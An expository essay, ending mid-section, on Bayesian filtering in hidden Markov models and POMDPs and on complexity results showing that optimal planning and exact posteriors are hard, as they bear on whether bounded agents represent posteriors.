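# Does the cost of exact Bayesian filtering push bounded agents away from representing posteriors?

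## Beliefs about hidden states, and the limits on an agent that forms them

Bayesian filtering tracks something that changes over time and can be observed only through unreliable signals. For example, a robot can use it to estimate its location from sensor readings that are sometimes wrong. The method assigns a probability to every state the hidden thing could be in, then updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule as each new signal arrives. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

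Control theorists proved in the 1960s that an agent acting under this sort of uncertainty can do as well as possible by basing its actions on the posterior. But for some models, the exact posterior seems to take too long for any realistic agent to compute, so such an agent would appear to have good reason to represent something else. An agent that performs well and has little memory to spare may therefore not represent the posterior, even though the optimality result might suggest that it would.

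### Hidden Markov models and POMDPs

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process whose unseen state changes at random and emits an observation at each step. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state (the Markov property), and the probability of each observation depends only on the state that emits it. The starting probabilities, a table of transition probabilities and a table of observation probabilities describe the whole process.

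A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an HMM in which an agent's actions affect the state and earn rewards. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) describes a frog on a pond in thick fog. The frog jumps between lily pads without being certain which one it is on, and it can gather information about its location before jumping.

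In this framework, gathering information is an action like any other. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that nearly everything an agent does both changes the world and gives the agent information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and one that drives on may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. In the standard model, the agent already knows the tables that describe how the world works and is uncertain only about the world's present state.

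### The filter equation

The belief state is the exact posterior probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. With N hidden states it is a list b of N numbers that add up to 1. The Bayesian filter is the rule that turns the last belief state, the last action and the new observation into the next belief state. In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues the new probability of a state s′, after action a and observation o, is

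b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o once the world is in s′. The sum in brackets is the predicted probability of s′ before the observation is taken into account, added up over every state the world could have been in previously. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The divisor is the overall probability of the observation, and it only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The same formula holds for an HMM, which has no actions, with every a deleted.

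In a small example that can be worked by hand, a valve is either stuck or free, and at each step it has a 0.1 chance of switching. A sensor sounds an alarm with probability 0.8 when the valve is stuck and 0.2 when it is free. Just before the first reading, the two states are equally likely.

When the sensor sounds, "stuck" gets the weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and "free" gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of "stuck" is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The valve may change state before the next reading. The probability that it was stuck and stayed stuck is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that it was free and became stuck is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the probability of "stuck" is now 0.74. When the sensor sounds again, the weights are 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 for "stuck" and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for "free", and the probability of "stuck" rises to 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92.

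If the valve could not move, two alarms would have given a probability of 0.94. Because it can switch, old evidence becomes less informative, and even a long run of alarms cannot raise the probability above about 0.96. The order of the evidence also matters. An alarm followed by silence leaves the probability at 0.42, while silence followed by an alarm leaves it at 0.58, so an agent that only counted alarms would lose information.

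How to update beliefs is less obvious when the agent also acts. Kaelbling and colleagues put an agent in a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike, and the agent starts in one of them with equal probability. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent goes east and does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It goes east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent can now be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though its two observations were identical.

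### Why the belief state is enough

Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief state. Given the present state, the past doesn't affect what happens next. So under any plan, the probability of a sequence of future observations and rewards is the average of its probabilities from each possible present state, weighted by the belief state. This probability is the same after both histories, so any plan that is best after one is also best after the other, and the agent doesn't need to remember which history occurred.

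The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it summarizes the history without losing anything relevant to the future. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits this point to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Monahan credits Striebel, who was working at about the same time, with proving it for a wide class of control problems.

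The averaging argument also implies that a plan's expected value is linear in the belief state. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) built an algorithm on this property in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. Suppose that shutting down the plant costs 1 and running it with a stuck valve costs 5. With one step left, the expected cost of running the plant is 5 times the probability that the valve is stuck, so the operator should shut down once that probability exceeds 0.2. Plotted against that probability, the expected reward of each choice is a straight line, and the best achievable reward is the higher of the two lines. Smallwood and Sondik showed that for any finite number of remaining steps, the best expected reward is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief state, though it may have very many pieces.

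An agent that kept only the most probable state could not do this. In the valve example, "free" is the more likely state, with a probability of 0.7, but the operator should still shut down. The result holds only if the agent's model is right and the observations arrive on time. Hauskrecht notes that the ordinary belief state is no longer sufficient when observations or actions are delayed.

### An optimal agent can use it, but need not

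The sufficiency theorem concerns what an agent may safely discard, and does not support the claim that an agent must represent its uncertainty probabilistically. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) nevertheless asserts, before stating the filter, that because the state is hidden "the agent must maintain a probabilistic representation of uncertainty."

The simplest counterexample is an agent that stores its whole history. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), a paper on planning in POMDPs, treats the history as what the agent knows and defines a policy as a rule from histories to actions, then introduces the belief state as something that depends on the history. Hauskrecht calls the starting probabilities together with the full record of actions and observations the "complete information state", and derives the equations for optimal control from it before mentioning belief states.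 White (1991), in *A Survey of Solution Techniques for the Partially Observed Markov Decision Process*, treats both the history and the belief state as sufficient statistics and gives an optimality equation for each. White's practical objection to using the history is that the number of possible histories grows geometrically with time. With two possible readings per step, there are more than a million histories after twenty steps.

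An optimal agent can also act without storing either the full record or the belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a policy tree, a plan that begins with one action and branches on each observation that might follow. For any given belief state and fixed number of remaining steps, some policy tree is optimal. The agent can follow it to the end by taking the branch that matches each observation, keeping track of its place in the tree without updating any probabilities. Whoever chose the tree used probabilities, but did so before the agent started acting. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated policy may require a very large tree.

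A more general account uses the agent state, meaning whatever an agent carries from one step to the next. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which an agent can act as well on its agent state as on the whole history. Given the chosen action, the agent state must predict both the expected reward and the next agent state as accurately as the whole history would. The belief state meets both conditions, but much smaller agent states sometimes do too. For example, a constant would meet them if the operator's pay did not depend on the valve.

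Sinha and Mahajan mention less trivial cases in some machine-repair problems and in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a standard engineering setting with linear dynamics, bell-curve noise and quadratic costs. In that control setting, the best action depends only on the posterior's mean, since the posterior's spread changes over time in a way that doesn't depend on the observations.

Whether a sufficient summary of the history must determine the posterior depends on the definition of sufficiency. Hauskrecht counts a summary as sufficient only if it gives the same probabilities for the hidden state as the full history does, so every sufficient summary determines the posterior. Sinha and Mahajan require only that the summary predict rewards and its own future states, so a summary can be enough for optimal action without determining the posterior. An argument that good agents must represent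 posteriors therefore has to explain why the task requires the stricter kind of sufficiency.

### Explicit and implicit posteriors, and four costs

An agent state that fixes the posterior may hold it explicitly or implicitly. An explicit posterior is a stored form of the belief state from which probabilities can be read quickly, like the number 0.92 in the valve example. An implicit posterior is stored data that fix the belief state, but computing probabilities from them may be slow. The raw history is an example. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) explains that anyone with the model, the starting probabilities and the history can calculate the belief state by running the filter from the beginning. "The agent represents the posterior" is a much weaker claim when the posterior is implicit, and evidence for one kind is not automatically evidence for the other.

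"Using the posterior" also combines four tasks with separate resource requirements: storing the agent state between steps, updating it when an observation arrives, reading answers out of it (such as how likely the valve is to be stuck), and choosing actions with it. The two forms of posterior divide memory and computation differently among these tasks. The comparison below is for a flat model, which lists every hidden state separately.

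| Cost | Explicit belief state, N hidden states | Raw history after t steps |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | N − 1 numbers, rounded to a fixed length | t observations and t actions |
| Updating | about N² multiplications | adding one entry to the record |
| Reading out | looking up a number or adding several | running the filter t times, about tN² multiplications |
| Choosing actions | needs a rule from belief states to actions | needs a rule from histories to actions |

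For a flat model with a modest N, the first three rows require few resources in either column. Kaelbling and colleagues divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which runs the filter, and a policy, which maps belief states to actions. They say the estimator is quite simple to construct from a given model, and most of their paper is about the policy. But when a model describes the state by many variables, the number of states is exponential in the length of the description. An explicit list of probabilities, one for each combination of values, may then be too large for any memory, even though a history of a few hundred readings still fits in a small one.

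The probabilities in the table are rounded. The exact probability that the valve is stuck is 4/5 after one alarm, 148/161 after two, 1076/1129 after three and 38948/40501 after four. The fractions keep getting longer, so even with two hidden states, an agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot store every belief state exactly. Any explicit posterior in a real machine or brain is an approximation, and the memory it needs depends on how much error the task allows.

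It also matters when the computation happens. A designer or a long training process may do the computation needed to find a good policy once, after which the agent only needs enough computation to apply it. The policy tree is an extreme case, since all the probability calculations are done in advance.

### What "hard" means

Some of these computational demands grow so quickly with the size of the model that theorists call the task intractable. They make this precise with complexity classes, which group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. A "problem" here is an infinite family of questions, such as "given this POMDP, can an agent earn at least this much reward?", and each particular question is an instance.

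P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP is the counterpart in which every "no" has such a proof. #P (read "sharp P") is the class of functions that count the short proofs for an NP problem, for example how many settings of its variables make a logical formula true. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

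A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The usual example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of the variables satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms each. If 3-SAT is in P, then so is all of NP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), Bill Gasarch gives this as one reason to believe that P and NP differ, and finds it more compelling than the many failed attempts to solve such problems quickly.

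P ≠ NP is believed but unproved, and nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE. Calling a task NP-hard therefore means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof leaves open whether P equals NP, and that it is still not known whether polynomial time is enough to compute the functions in #P.

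A month earlier OpenAI had refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, under which 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm also counts solutions, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Hardness theorems that assume only P ≠ NP are therefore unaffected, but those that assume the exponential-time hypothesis now have a false premise, though their conclusions may still be true.

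Hardness in this sense is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow or wrong on some instances, but this doesn't establish how common those instances are or whether any agent will ever meet one. Such problems are often easier in practice. Kaelbling and colleagues give an algorithm whose intermediate results could be exponentially larger than its final answer, but they report that this seems to happen rarely. Fortnow goes further in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), writing that AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the good consequences that P = NP would have had.

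A second gap between these theorems and any actual agent is that the theorems concern algorithms that take the model as input and must work for every model of a certain kind. An agent that evolution or training has fitted to one environment has to handle only one model, and the fitting may have already done the difficult part of the computation.

### Two pressures on a bounded agent

The number of possible histories grows at every step, so an agent with limited memory must eventually use the same agent state for two different histories, which theorists call aliasing. Aliasing is harmless when the two histories lead to the same belief state, and it should do little harm when they lead to nearly the same one. If the task is rich enough for most differences in belief to matter, an agent short of memory should group histories roughly by the posteriors they lead to. Selection theorems, which derive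 facts about an agent's internal structure from its success at a range of tasks, are attempts to prove this.

A limit on computing doesn't push an agent in such an obvious direction. An agent watching the valve could skip the arithmetic and believe the latest reading. It would be right 80% of the time and would disagree with the filter only occasionally, for instance after two silences and an alarm, when the probability that the valve is stuck is still just 0.44. This rule discards information for no good reason if filtering takes little computation, but it might be the best available if filtering takes a lot.

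Whether cost pushes agents away from posteriors depends on which of the four costs is high and whether the alternatives avoid it. If finding the optimal action is hard even given the model and the history, an agent gains nothing by replacing the posterior with a different agent state, because it still has to find that action. But if the hard part is computing exact probabilities from the agent state, and the task never requires them, an agent can skip that computation without losing any reward.

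## Proofs that choosing optimal actions is hard

Even when a belief state is easy to store and update, using it to choose the best action can take far longer. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If the agent can see the state, the same task takes polynomial time.

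### Turning a formula into a POMDP

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "there is" or "for all". An example is "there is x₁ such that for all x₂, (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂)", where the two expressions in brackets are called clauses. This formula is true because setting x₁ to true satisfies both clauses whatever x₂ is. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete when the formula may switch between "there is" and "for all" any number of times.

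A formula of this kind describes a game. One player sets the "there is" variables and an opponent sets the "for all" variables, in the order in which they appear. The formula is true if the first player can satisfy every clause whatever the opponent does. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis replace the first player with the agent and the opponent with coin flips. Before the first move, one clause is selected at random. The agent sees the value of every variable but never learns which clause was selected. At the end it receives a penalty of 1 if that clause is unsatisfied, and no penalty otherwise.

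In the example, the agent moves first. If it makes x₁ true, both clauses hold and the cost is 0. If it makes x₁ false, the first clause holds only if x₂ is true, and the second only if x₂ is false. The coin then satisfies whichever clause chance selected half the time, so the expected cost is 1/2. The best expected cost is therefore 0.

The best expected cost is 0 exactly when the formula is true. If the formula is true, the agent can follow the first player's winning strategy, and every clause holds however the coins land. If the formula is false, every strategy leaves some clause unsatisfied for some sequence of coin flips. That clause and that sequence both have positive probability, so the expected cost is above 0. The proof depends on hiding the selected clause from the agent, which could otherwise satisfy that clause and ignore the others.

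The order of the variables matters too. Take the clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂), which together require the two variables to differ. If the agent has to set x₁ before the coin sets x₂, its expected loss is 1/4 whichever value it picks. If the coin comes first, the agent can choose the opposite of x₂ and incur no loss. In a long formula, a good early choice has to leave the agent a good reply to every later coin flip.

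The POMDP is not much larger than the formula. It has six states for each pair of a clause and a variable, because the variable may be waiting for a value, newly true or newly false, and in each case the selected clause may or may not already be satisfied. There are also two final states for each clause and one starting state, which makes 6mn + 2m + 1 states for n variables and m clauses, or 29 in the example. A fast planning algorithm for POMDPs could therefore be used to decide quantified formulas quickly, and so to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Planning is also in PSPACE itself, because an algorithm can search the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time. The search may take exponential time, but the algorithm only needs to keep the current branch and a few running totals in memory.

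### A simple belief state and a hard decision

The belief state in this POMDP is very simple. The agent's observations carry no information about which clause chance selected, so each of the m clauses keeps a probability of 1/m throughout. Only the set of satisfied clauses changes, and the agent can work that out from the values it has seen. The belief state therefore amounts to m yes-or-no entries, which the agent updates by marking the clauses that the latest value satisfies.

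With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the POMDP has 240,801 states, but only 400 of them have positive probability at any moment. A cheap computer could update this belief state in well under a second. Choosing the first action by exhaustive search could mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) settings of the variables. Faster algorithms skip many of these settings, but nobody knows one that takes polynomial time on every formula.

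*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) restates the problem as whether some strategy can avoid a set of forbidden state-action pairs with probability 1. The answer depends on which states are possible, not on how probable each one is, so the agent doesn't need the probabilities. It would face the same decision if it kept only a list of possible states, or if it remembered the variables' values and never considered the clauses.

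A small change to the construction makes choosing a single optimal action at least as hard as deciding whether the formula is true. Suppose the agent may pay a small fee at the start instead of playing. If the formula is false and has u "for all" variables, even the best strategy costs at least 1/(m × 2ᵘ). If the fee is lower than this, the optimal first action is to play when the formula is true and to pay the fee when it is false.

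### What preparation can achieve

This result might not apply to an agent fitted to one environment if evolution or training did the hard computation beforehand. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis address this possibility in a corollary that allows unlimited time for that computation.

The corollary uses the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether a short proof exists. At the second level, one must decide whether there is a short string x such that, for all short strings y, the pair (x, y) passes a quick check. Higher levels allow more switches between "there is" and "for all", but each level has a fixed limit. In a quantified formula, the number of switches can grow with the formula's length, and most theorists believe that no single level covers all such formulas.

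Suppose that every POMDP had a polynomial-length string of precomputed information, and that one polynomial-time program could read this string and the history so far and always output an optimal action. A quantified formula would then be true exactly when there is a string such that, for all sequences of coin flips and all selected clauses, the program's actions satisfy the clause. This condition has only two quantifiers, however many the formula had, so all of PSPACE would lie at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless PSPACE does lie at that level, some POMDPs have no such string.

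The string could be a lookup table, a set of rules or the weights of a trained network. The program may read the complete history, so it can also run the Bayesian filter and get the exact posterior with little computation. The corollary guarantees that, even with the posterior, any polynomial limit on the string's length and the program's running time is too low for choosing optimal actions in some POMDPs. A particular environment could still have a short optimal policy.

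### Settling for a good policy

An agent that fails at the tasks in this proof could lose very little. In the version with 100 variables, half of them set by coins, the fee would be less than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so an agent that wrongly paid it would hardly be worse off. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) argue more generally that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the 1987 theorem only rules out policies whose error is exponentially small.

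*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) had already closed most of this gap by proving that, if P ≠ PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best achievable reward to within any fixed fraction for every POMDP with nonnegative rewards. Under that assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee even an estimate between 1% and 100% of the true value.

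Their construction starts with formulas in which coin flips set the "for all" variables and the player tries to satisfy the whole formula with high probability. A theorem Shamir proved in 1992 lets us translate any PSPACE problem into such formulas with a large gap, meaning that the best strategy wins either almost always or almost never. The hard part is preserving this gap in a POMDP. Testing one random clause no longer works, because a player who fails the formula may still satisfy most of its clauses, so the reward has to depend on all of them.

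A POMDP whose hidden state recorded every variable's value would need exponentially many states. Lusena and colleagues therefore let the hidden state record the value of just one variable, chosen at random, and make the agent supply the values a second time while the process runs through the clauses. The agent could cheat by giving a variable different values in different clauses, but if it changes the value of the recorded variable, it goes to a state from which it can earn no more reward. They repeat the game enough times to make cheating a poor strategy overall.

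Lusena and colleagues point out that the theorem is about the worst case. They write that algorithm designers "should not waste time working toward both guarantees at once", meaning guarantees of speed and quality.

Golowich and colleagues use the same construction to extend the result on preparation. They allow the prepared string to have quasipolynomial length, up to 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ for a POMDP of size n and some constant c. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They also require only a policy whose expected total reward is within a fixed ε of the best, with each reward between 0 and 1. If every POMDP had such a string, the exponential hierarchy, a counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy with exponentially longer strings, would collapse to its second level, which few theorists expect.

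Their proof differs from the 1987 argument only in how it checks a proposed policy. When good and bad cases lie far apart, a checker can simulate the policy many times, average the rewards and accept if the average is high enough, instead of going through all coin flips. If good policies had short descriptions, those descriptions would be short, checkable evidence for every "yes" answer in PSPACE, which includes the "no" answers to NP problems.

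### Planning without a time limit

These results assume that the agent acts for a limited number of steps. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it, even with unlimited time and memory. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* by adapting a known result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of letters and changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can always determine whether some string would bring the automaton to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold.

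If the letters are actions and the agent observes nothing, the automaton is a POMDP and each string is a plan. Computing the posterior after a given plan takes only a few multiplications per step. But it is undecidable whether any of the infinitely many plans pushes the posterior over the threshold.

Discounting makes this much less serious. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 180 steps adds less than 0.002 to a total that could be as high as 20. An agent could ignore those later steps and still come close enough to the optimum for almost any purpose, if it could solve the 180-step problem. Madani and colleagues show that without discounting, even approximating the optimum is undecidable.

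### Looking for a small controller

An agent might look for the best policy that fits in a small memory instead of the best policy overall. The extreme case is a memoryless controller, which chooses each action from the latest observation alone. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless controller is NP-hard, and Lusena and colleagues give a version of the argument.

One proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a POMDP with one state for each appearance of a variable in a clause. The agent sees which variable it is at but not which clause, and its action assigns that variable true or false. If the value satisfies the clause, the process moves to the next clause; otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause. The agent earns 1 for getting through every clause and 0 if it runs out of variables in one of them. A memoryless agent has to give a variable the same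 value wherever it appears, so it can earn the reward only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

The same task is trivial for an agent with a little memory. The process starts in a known state and moves deterministically, so an agent that kept track of the state would always know it. The agent could give a variable one value in the first clause and the opposite value in the second, and so earn the reward even for a contradictory formula. The belief state here assigns all its probability to a single state, and choosing actions is hard because the agent is not allowed to use that belief state.

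Finding an approximately optimal controller is also hard. Lusena and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless controller whose reward is at least a fixed fraction of the best one's, or even one that does at least as well as the average memoryless controller.

A controller can also choose its actions at random, which sometimes works much better. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied the simplest version, a "blind" controller that receives no observations, has no memory and draws every action from one fixed distribution. They proved that finding the best distribution is NP-hard.

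The proof by Vlassis and colleagues uses networks of points joined by lines. At each step the agent chooses a point to move to, and it is penalized if it chooses its present point or one joined to it. To keep the penalty low, it should spread its choices over as many points as possible, no two of which are joined. The lowest achievable penalty therefore gives the size of the largest set of unjoined points, and finding that size is a standard NP-hard problem. Vlassis and colleagues could not place the blind-controller problem in NP, and they show that doing so would settle long-standing questions about comparing sums of square roots.

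Together with the results that Vlassis and colleagues and Lusena and colleagues collect from earlier work, this gives roughly the following picture.

| What the controller uses | Finding out how well the best one does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with one action repeated forever | in P |
| Nothing, with fixed probabilities for the actions | NP-hard |
| The latest observation | NP-complete |
| The latest observation, with random actions | NP-hard |
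| The latest observation and the time | NP-complete |
| The whole history, over a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| The whole history, with no limit on steps | undecidable |

Restricting the memory lowers the complexity class but rarely makes the problem easy. Particular tasks may be exceptions. For example, Lusena and colleagues mention a well-known maze in which one bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy.

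### Why these results apply to every agent

The PSPACE-hardness theorem applies to the task of finding an optimal action given a model and a history, regardless of how the agent does it. An agent could turn the history into a posterior, a list of possible states or a pattern of activity that nobody can interpret. If it then chose an optimal action for every POMDP in polynomial time, P would equal PSPACE. Replacing the posterior with another agent state therefore cannot remove the hardness.

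In these examples, the hard step is choosing an optimal action from the posterior, not computing the posterior. For a flat model, an agent can compute the posterior from the history in polynomial time. If it could then choose an optimal action quickly, it could get from the history to an optimal action quickly, which is impossible when the hardness theorem applies. Factored models are different, because computing probabilities from them may itself be intractable.

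The theorems weaken one argument for posteriors. Selection theorems assume that an agent performs optimally or nearly optimally. If no feasible agent can perform that well on a family of tasks, the assumption is false for those tasks, and the selection theorems don't apply to real agents there. An agent that falls well short of the optimum might keep a posterior and plan badly with it, or keep something cruder and do just as well, and the hardness of planning doesn't favor either possibility.

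How much this weakens the argument depends on the tasks. In the 1987 construction, the agent never gets evidence about the selected clause, which is the one thing it needs to know. Golowich and colleagues make a similar complaint about the 1987 paper's simpler NP-hardness construction, where the agent observes nothing. Real sensors are usually more useful. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) prove in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that near-optimal planning takes far less time when every observation gives a reasonable chance of guessing the state. The premise of near-optimality may well hold in such environments.

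### Beliefs and plans in robotics

Robotics researchers noticed early on that tracking a belief was easier than planning with it. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, report that robots could easily compute beliefs over a million states in real time, citing work from 1999. Exact optimal policies seemed infeasible for environments with more than a few dozen states. Pineau and colleagues attribute this limit to the complexity of the optimal policies and not directly to the number of states. They assume the belief is available and approximate the policy. Their method handled about a thousand states, roughly ten times as many as more traditional techniques.

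A full transition table for a million states has 10¹² entries, so updating a belief over that many states in real time requires some structure. A robot moving through a building can only reach nearby positions in one step, which makes nearly all the entries zero. The robots' success therefore shows only that filtering takes little compute in some large models.

Planners have improved a great deal since then. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared several on RockSample, a standard test in which a robot on a grid uses a noisy sensor to find out which rocks are worth collecting. SARSOP, an offline planner that computes a near-optimal policy before the robot starts, handled a version with 247,808 states but could not run on one with 7,372,800, because the model was too large to generate and store.

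Sampling-based planners did run on the larger version. They simulate possible futures instead of working through the full model, but they lack SARSOP's guarantee. The best of them, an online planner that computes for up to three seconds before each step, earned an average of 18.3, and the offline planner from You and colleagues earned 16.3. Nobody knows how close either is to the optimum, because SARSOP, which could have supplied a benchmark, doesn't run on this version.

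In RockSample, the exact posterior can be small even though the state space is large. The largest version has a 15 × 15 grid and 15 rocks, each good or bad, which gives 225 × 2¹⁵ states. But the robot knows its own position, and each sensor reading is about one rock. If the rocks' qualities are independent at the start, they stay independent, and the exact posterior is 15 probabilities, one per rock. The planner still has to decide which rocks to visit and which to sense again.

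The number of states is also a poor measure of how hard planning is. In Laser Tag, another of the tests, a robot chases a target around a small grid. The problem has only 5,830 states but about 1.5 million possible observations. The offline planner of You and colleagues, which did well on the largest RockSample, failed to produce a complete policy for Laser Tag in three hours and scored −19.4, against −8.8 for the best online planner.

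Other recent work also trades exact optimality for tractability. Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, applied an approximate online planner to a helicopter emergency in Corsica that needed about 150 steps of planning. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, ran up to 60,000 simulations in parallel on a graphics processor and found near-optimal policies at least 20 times more efficiently than the previous best parallel planner. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) still describes optimal offline solutions as suited to small problems and online sampling as the practical choice for larger ones.

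These engineers had limited computing power, so they had to reduce computation somewhere. Hoerger et al. represent the posterior approximately, as a large sample of possible states, and search only part of the tree of future actions. You et al. attach a belief to every node of their policy while building it, and merge nodes with similar beliefs. The finished policy, like a policy tree, can run without calculating beliefs.

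## Proofs that computing the exact posterior is hard

The planning proofs use flat models, where filtering takes little computation. A factored model, which describes the hidden state by many variables, can have far more states than any agent could list. Thirty on-off variables have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. At eight bytes per probability, the belief state fills 8.6 gigabytes, and a full transition table would have about 10¹⁸ entries. A computer doing a trillion multiplications per second would take 13 days to do one update with that table.

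The model itself can be tiny. If each variable's next value depends on the present values of three variables, eight probabilities describe how it changes, and 240 describe how all thirty change. Sparse models also allow faster updates. If the thirty variables change independently, a program can update the list of a billion probabilities one variable at a time, with about 64 billion multiplications, which takes that computer less than a tenth of a second. But every extra variable doubles the length of the list, so with sixty variables it would fill about nine billion gigabytes.

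The standard form of such a model is a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of a few other variables, called its parents. In a dynamic Bayesian network, some parents belong to the previous time step. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) describes two ways to filter with one. A program can "unroll" the network, adding a new copy of the variables at each step and answering questions about the whole network, which grows without limit. Or it can carry the belief state forward, using each posterior as the prior for the next step. This keeps the network the same size, but exact methods become intractable when the state has many variables. Only the second method requires an explicit posterior, since unrolling leaves the posterior implicit in the record of observations.

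### How independent variables become correlated

The robot in RockSample needed only one probability per rock, because each sensor reading concerned a single rock and the rocks didn't affect one another. When variables do affect one another, separate probabilities aren't enough to represent the posterior.

Suppose pumps A and B are each faulty with probability 1/2, independently, and a faulty A always damages B within one time step. After that step, both pumps are faulty with probability 1/2, only B is faulty with probability 1/4, and both work with probability 1/4. So A is faulty with probability 1/2 and B with probability 3/4. An agent that kept only these two numbers and treated the faults as independent would give a probability of 1/8 to A being faulty while B works, even though that can't happen.

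Such correlations spread from neighbor to neighbor. In a row of thirty pumps, where each pump's condition depends on its own previous condition and its neighbors', the pumps in the middle have influenced both the first and last pumps after fifteen steps. By then every pair of pumps can be correlated, and the belief state generally doesn't split into independent parts.

Observations can also correlate variables, even ones that never change. For example, suppose an agent is tracking three hidden bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent learns, one at a time, that three statements about the bits are true.

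| Latest thing learned | Combinations still possible | Pr(x₁ = 1) | Pr(x₂ = 1) | Pr(x₃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | all eight | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| not x₁ or x₃ | 010, 011, 101, 111 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| not x₂ or not x₃ | 010, 101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The posterior now gives 010 and 101 a probability of 1/2 each. The agent has ruled out the other six combinations, and it knows that x₂ differs from the other two bits. But the probability of each bit on its own (its marginal) is still 1/2, as it was at the start. An agent that stored only the marginals would have lost everything it had learned. If it then learned that x₁ was 1, it would still give each of the other two bits a probability of 1/2, although the full posterior would imply that x₂ is 0 and x₃ is 1.

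This posterior does have a short summary: x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, x₂ is the opposite of x₁, and x₃ equals x₁. So even when marginals fail, the posterior may have another compact form. The hardness theorems are broader because they apply to anything an agent might store.

### From probabilities to counting

The three statements are the clauses of a logical formula, and 010 and 101 are its solutions. At each step, the Bayesian filter divides by the probability of the new observation, which was 3/4, then 2/3, then 1/2. The product of these probabilities is 1/4, the fraction of the eight combinations that satisfy all three clauses, so the filter's divisors give the number of solutions.

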